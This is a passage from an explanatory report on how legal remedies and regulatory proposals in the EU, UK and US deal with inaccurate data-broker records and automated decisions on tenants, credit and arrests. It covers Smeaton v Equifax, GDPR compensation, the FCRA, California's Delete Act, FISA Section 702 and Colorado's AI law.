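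Information on its own is still not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the older directive that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

Data supplied continuously to software may be different. The new directive also covers digital services that a product needs to work, and gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example. A broker's live feed into screening software looks similar, so one could reasonably argue that wrong data could make the software defective, though no court has yet had the chance to decide.

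Even if that argument succeeds, it won't help the refused tenant much. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own, so a tenant would need to show something like a diagnosed illness caused by the refusal. The directive could apply if hospital software imports a patient's allergies from an outside supplier but leaves out penicillin, and the patient is injured.

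### Smeaton v Equifax

Britain kept the GDPR's main duties after leaving the EU, so British law also requires the broker and the agent to take reasonable steps to keep records accurate. The leading British case on how much care a credit agency must take predates the GDPR.

A county court made Keith Smeaton bankrupt in 2001 and rescinded the order in 2002. Equifax left the bankruptcy on his file until 2006, according to 5RB's *Smeaton v Equifax Plc* (2013). Smeaton, a businessman, claimed £500,000 in compensation, Pinsent Masons reported. The trial judge found Equifax liable under data protection law and for negligence.

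The Court of Appeal reversed this in February 2013. Lord Justice Davis wrote that the law did not impose "an absolute and unqualified obligation" to ensure that all data were accurate (quoted in Panopticon's *Court of Appeal gives judgment on credit reference agencies and accuracy*, 2013). A company that got data from someone else did not break the accuracy rule if it had taken reasonable steps to check the data and had noted any objection from the person it described. The court also held that Equifax did not owe Smeaton a separate duty of care in negligence, partly because data protection law already set out when such companies were liable.

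Smeaton's record was true when Equifax obtained it but became misleading when the court rescinded the order, and Equifax would have needed a reliable way to find that out. The refused tenant has a stronger case, because the eviction was someone else's and the broker could have compared birth dates. Parliament has also replaced the 1998 Act that provided the special protection for data from third parties. Reasonableness still matters under the present law, so the case remains useful to brokers, but a court need not reach the same result today.

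### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

Since February 2026, British law has been more permissive than EU law about decisions made by computer. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in Britain. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

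The new rules cover significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The controller must tell people about such a decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene, and contest it. An employee who clicks "refuse" whenever the score is below 40 is probably not meaningfully involved, so the safeguards would probably still apply if an agent's decisions went through such an employee.

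A British letting agent can therefore let software refuse tenants without first finding an exception that allows it, and the safeguards may apply only after the refusal. It is unclear whether the broker's score would itself count as a decision in Britain. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

### What the refused tenant could recover

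Under Article 82 of the GDPR, which Britain has kept in similar form, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. This is better for applicants than American law, under which they usually have to show that the agency's procedures were unreasonable.

If both the broker and the agent broke the rules and share responsibility for the damage, the applicant can claim the full amount from either. Suppose the applicant had to rent another flat for a year at an extra €200 a month, losing €2,400. They could claim all of it from the agent, even if the broker had made the original mistake. If a court held the broker 75% responsible, the agent could then recover €1,800 from the broker. The applicant doesn't have to work out which company was more at fault, and can still claim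 from the agent if the broker has gone out of business.

The agent's best defence would be that it took reasonable care, for example by comparing birth dates and asking the applicant about the eviction. If the broker had also supplied the wrong birth date, this defence might protect the agent but not the broker. If both companies had acted reasonably, the applicant, like Smeaton, might recover nothing.

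The applicant also has to prove the damage. The Court of Justice has held that a breach alone is not enough, although distress can count and need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. American law allows awards for wilful violations without proof of a loss, but the GDPR does not. Proving the €2,400 loss could be difficult if ten equally good applicants wanted the flat, because this applicant would probably not have got it anyway.

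## Proposals for regulation

Most current proposals are American because European law already gives the refused tenant many of the rights that American reformers want. The table shows each proposal's status in December 2026 and which failures it would do most to prevent. A missing remedy means that people cannot see or correct a record about them, or get compensation for the harm it caused.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Failures it would reduce |
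|---|---|---|
| Federal rule applying the FCRA to more brokers | Dead; the regulator withdrew it in May 2025 | False records, wrong matches, missing remedies |
| State versions of that rule | Proposed in May 2026; no state appears to have adopted one | The same |
| California's Delete Act | Law; brokers have processed requests since August 2026 | False records in marketing files |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | The 2024 bill is dead; supporters want a similar ban in a surveillance law | Irrelevant use by government |
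| California's rules on automated decisions | Final; apply from 1 January 2027 | Missing remedies |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Law; applies from 1 January 2027, with detailed rules still in draft in October | Missing remedies, false records after a refusal |
| Industry accountability frameworks | Voluntary | Tampering and missing remedies, at firms that take part |

### Extending the Fair Credit Reporting Act to more brokers

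A broker can often avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act by selling data for marketing only, even if a customer then uses it to refuse a tenant. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule to close this gap. The National Consumer Law Center's *Regulate Data Brokers Using State Fair Credit Reporting Laws or DELETE Acts* explains that, under the rule, the Act would have covered a broker if a customer used its data for a decision such as hiring or lending, whatever purpose the customer had given. Credit histories, credit scores, debt payments, and income or financial tier would generally have counted as consumer reports for any buyer. A shop could no longer have bought income estimates to decide who gets a catalogue, because the Act does not allow the sale of consumer reports for marketing.

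This rule would have dealt with more of the failures than any other proposal. It would have extended the Act's duties on accuracy, access, disputes and notice to many more brokers and their customers. But those duties already applied to the regulated background checks in the New Jersey audit, and most of those checks still contained a false charge.

The rule might have had little effect on arrests. It also covered credit headers, through which ICE can get a card customer's address. But the FCRA lets credit bureaus give government agencies a person's name, addresses and employers, so ICE might still have been able to get the address.

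Industry groups objected that banks and investigators need credit headers to catch fraud. But the Act lets a company get a report for a transaction the customer has started, such as opening an account, so ordinary identity checks could have continued. The objection is stronger for investigations of people who have not started a transaction.

The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, so a later administration would have to start again. A year later, NCLC urged states to act. About half of states have their own credit reporting laws, and about a dozen of these laws, including New York's and New Jersey's, define a consumer report roughly as broadly as the federal Act does. Those states could apply their laws to brokers through regulations or guidance. Vermont's definition does not depend on the purpose of the report, so a broker should not be able to avoid the law there by labeling its data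 "marketing only". Massachusetts's law covers only credit information, so it would not cover a conviction.

The main legal risk is federal pre-emption, where a federal law overrides a state one. NCLC thinks the FCRA probably would not prevent a state from clarifying whom its own law covers. It also points out that companies covered by the FCRA get some protection from defamation claims and are exempt from several state privacy laws. A broker that denies being covered cannot claim either benefit.

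Congress could still rule out some of these options. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that in April 2026 House Republicans proposed a privacy law that would override state privacy laws and would not let individuals sue.

### Registration and deletion

California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents have data brokers delete their personal data. A duty to delete data is easier to enforce than a duty to keep it accurate. Residents make one request through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform. Since 1 August 2026, every registered broker has had to process new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data it holds on those people, including inferences. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) reports that over half a million people, a little over 1% of Californians, had signed up by August.

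Other states are following. Connecticut will require brokers to register from January 2027 and to process deletion requests by October 2028, according to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026). New Jersey's new law sets registration fees of $5,000 to $1.5 million a year. But the state has given businesses until spring to register, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

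The best evidence on whether brokers obey such laws dates from 2025, before California's platform opened. Gueorguieva and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers then registered in the state, both before and after the 1 July deadline for publishing how many privacy requests each broker had received. After the deadline, 9% had published every required figure and 45% had published none.

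The researchers then examined the request processes of 250 brokers. They picked 50 at random from those that had published no figures, and 200 from the rest, spread evenly between brokers with few requests and brokers with many. They weighted the results to represent all 522 brokers.

| What the broker did | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| Broke at least one rule on handling requests | 72% |
| Did not let people use all six of their privacy rights | 43% |
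| Demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it | 37% |
| Had at least one feature that made requests harder | 64% |
| Made people fill in several forms with the same information | 43% |

One broker made people solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human. The researchers counted these obstacles separately from violations, so the 64% is not the share of brokers that broke the law.

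The 9% measures whether brokers published figures, not whether they deleted data. Those that did publish figures reported fulfilling more than 80% of most kinds of request. But their figures are not very reliable. When the researchers compared 457 brokers' published numbers with those in the state's 2026 registry, only 27 matched exactly.

The Delete Act does not require brokers to report how many people asked them to correct a record. That number would be a better measure of accuracy than the number of deletions, since people may delete a file that is entirely true.

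Brokers face no fine for failing to publish the figures, but they can be fined $200 a day for failing to register. A Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, the equivalent of 182 days of fines, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Individuals generally cannot sue and have to complain to the state agency. Stanford HAI recommends letting them sue and requiring brokers to report in a standard format.

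Even if every broker complied, much of the data used for decisions would remain after deletion. The law exempts public records, such as court files, and data covered by the FCRA. The refused tenant could get a marketing broker to delete a wrong guess about their income, but probably couldn't get a tenant-screening company to delete its record of a stranger's eviction.

Deletion also makes the remaining files less complete, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. Losing the records of 1% of residents would barely change a broker's overall coverage, but it could matter a lot to those people if, for example, a bank could not confirm that they exist.

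Deletion could even cause wrong matches. In the earlier example of a fairly rare name, a search of 250 million records by name and birth date found the applicant and, on average, 0.1 strangers. If the applicant has deleted their record, the search will still find a stranger about one time in ten, and a deployer that assumes everyone is in the file will not notice that the match is wrong.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) raises one of the two main objections to deletion. It argues that consumer choice may be inappropriate where companies use data to prevent fraud, since a fraudster could also ask to be deleted. The exemptions for data covered by federal financial laws address much of this objection.

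Brokers could also argue that the Delete Act restricts their free speech, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. But Vermont's law singled out drug marketing, while the Delete Act applies however the customer plans to use the data and lets each resident decide whether to have their data deleted. A federal appeals court also upheld the FCRA's limits on selling marketing lists in *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001). No court appears to have ruled on the Delete Act itself.

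### Limits on government purchases

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a court order to get, such as the locations of people's phones. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Senate never voted on it, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

Supporters now want Congress to include a similar ban when it renews Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, which can include messages to and from Americans. It expired on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 under an existing court approval.

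On 12 November, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a court order before agencies search this material for Americans' communications. They also asked it to close the "data broker loophole", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Demand Progress' *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!* opposes any renewal that leaves the loophole open.

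Some members of both parties want to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November it was not settled whether the bill would include it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees support renewal this year, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes it without major reforms. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse.

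People in this debate often confuse searching data the government has already collected with buying data from brokers. FBI searches for Americans' communications rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025, still far below the 119,383 in 2022. In a petition against both practices, Demand Progress cites the recent rise, but those numbers do not measure how often agencies buy data.

Opponents of a warrant rule argue that it would slow urgent investigations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) replies that the pending Government Surveillance Reform Act makes exceptions for emergencies, and that investigators with good evidence against someone could get a warrant. This reply is about searches of collected communications, so it would hold for data purchases only if a ban on them had similar exceptions.

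The Biden administration made a different objection to the 2024 bill, arguing that private companies and foreign governments could still buy the same data. A federal law passed that year addresses part of that objection by barring brokers from selling sensitive data on Americans to foreign adversaries. Private companies can still buy the data, but they don't have the government's power to arrest people.

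A warrant requirement would mainly prevent irrelevant use. A judge would ask why officers suspected a particular person, and an "immigration nexus" would be a poor answer. But the judge would usually have no way of knowing that an address was wrong. The 2024 bill focused on data from phones and online accounts, so it probably would not have stopped ICE from buying an address taken from a credit card application.

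### Duties on organisations that use automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but never put it into effect. The AI company xAI sued over it in April 2026, and enforcement stopped. On 14 May the state replaced it with a narrower law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) still described enforcement as suspended in October. It is unclear whether the suspension covers the new law, since xAI had challenged the old one. The state's draft rules of 6 October keep the start date of 1 January 2027.

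California's regulations on automated decisions take effect the same day. The table is based on a comparison in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
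| Systems covered | Those that make decisions without real human involvement | Those that play more than a minor part in a decision and affect the outcome |
| Decisions covered | Lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare | The same, plus insurance and essential government services |
| Before the decision | A detailed notice, including any right to opt out | A short notice that the organisation uses such a system |
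| Afterwards | Access to an explanation; a human appeal if there is no opt-out, with exceptions | An explanation of a refusal or worse terms, and a chance to correct factual errors |

Suppose a small landlord in each state uses software that rejects an applicant because it mistakenly links them to a stranger's eviction. The landlord in California is probably exempt. A larger Californian landlord could stay outside the rules by having an employee review each score, but the employee would have to understand the score, consider other relevant information and have the authority to overrule it. This is stricter than requiring somebody to click "approve", and a reviewer who met the standard might well catch the error.

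Colorado's law would cover both landlords. The tenant could correct the eviction record but not the score, because the law doesn't let people correct opinions, predictions or scores. Correcting the record would help only if the landlord then reconsidered the application and the flat was still available. If the mistake were in a broker's estimate of the tenant's income, the landlord might call the estimate a prediction and refuse to correct it.

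Businesses object mainly to the cost and the short notice. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes the final rules. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

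The Chamber is right that a few weeks is too short to redesign a screening system. But cost is a weaker argument against letting people correct records, because a business has to act only when a person it has refused asks for a correction. Checking a disputed eviction may take little more than looking up a court file.

### Industry accountability frameworks

The leading industry alternative comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), part of Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm that advises companies on privacy. CIPL's framework has seven elements, including oversight by senior managers, risk assessment, staff training and openness about how a company uses data. None of the elements specifically requires a broker to check whether its records are accurate.

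CIPL recommends limiting which employees can access personal data and logging who opens it, when and why. Such a log might have helped TransUnion find its bribed employee sooner. CIPL also describes a broker that gives anyone in the United States a report on the data it holds about them, even where state law does not require it. These reports at least let people find errors in their data.

Careless brokers can ignore any voluntary framework. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership replies that accountability is a way of carrying out legal duties, not a substitute for them, and it also supports a comprehensive federal privacy law. It argues that broad restrictions give brokers little credit for investing in good practice. That may be true, but most brokers in the Stanford study did not meet a legal duty to publish a few figures about themselves, so they are unlikely to volunteer for something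 more demanding.

### What the proposals leave out

None of these proposals would give a clear remedy to someone arrested because of a wrong match. The FCRA proposals concern decisions such as hiring and lending, and neither state lists arrests among the automated decisions its rules cover. A ban on government purchases would limit what data police can buy, but would not require them to check whether a record belongs to the person they arrest.

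The proposals also do little to reveal where brokers get their data. California's registry identifies brokers and some kinds of customers, but not the supplier of a particular record. Applying the FCRA to more brokers would let people ask for the sources of the information in their own files. It would not require a broker to tell a deployer that a second broker got the same record from the same supplier, so the deployer could still treat the second copy as independent confirmation.

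Tampering gets even less attention. Reasonable procedures under the FCRA might include controls on employees, and some state laws require brokers to have security programmes. But no proposal specifically requires brokers to sign the data they deliver or keep a history of changes to each record. The proposals would also do little about errors that begin in official records, so brokers and deployers could follow every proposed rule and still treat Kipf as dead because of his false death certificate.
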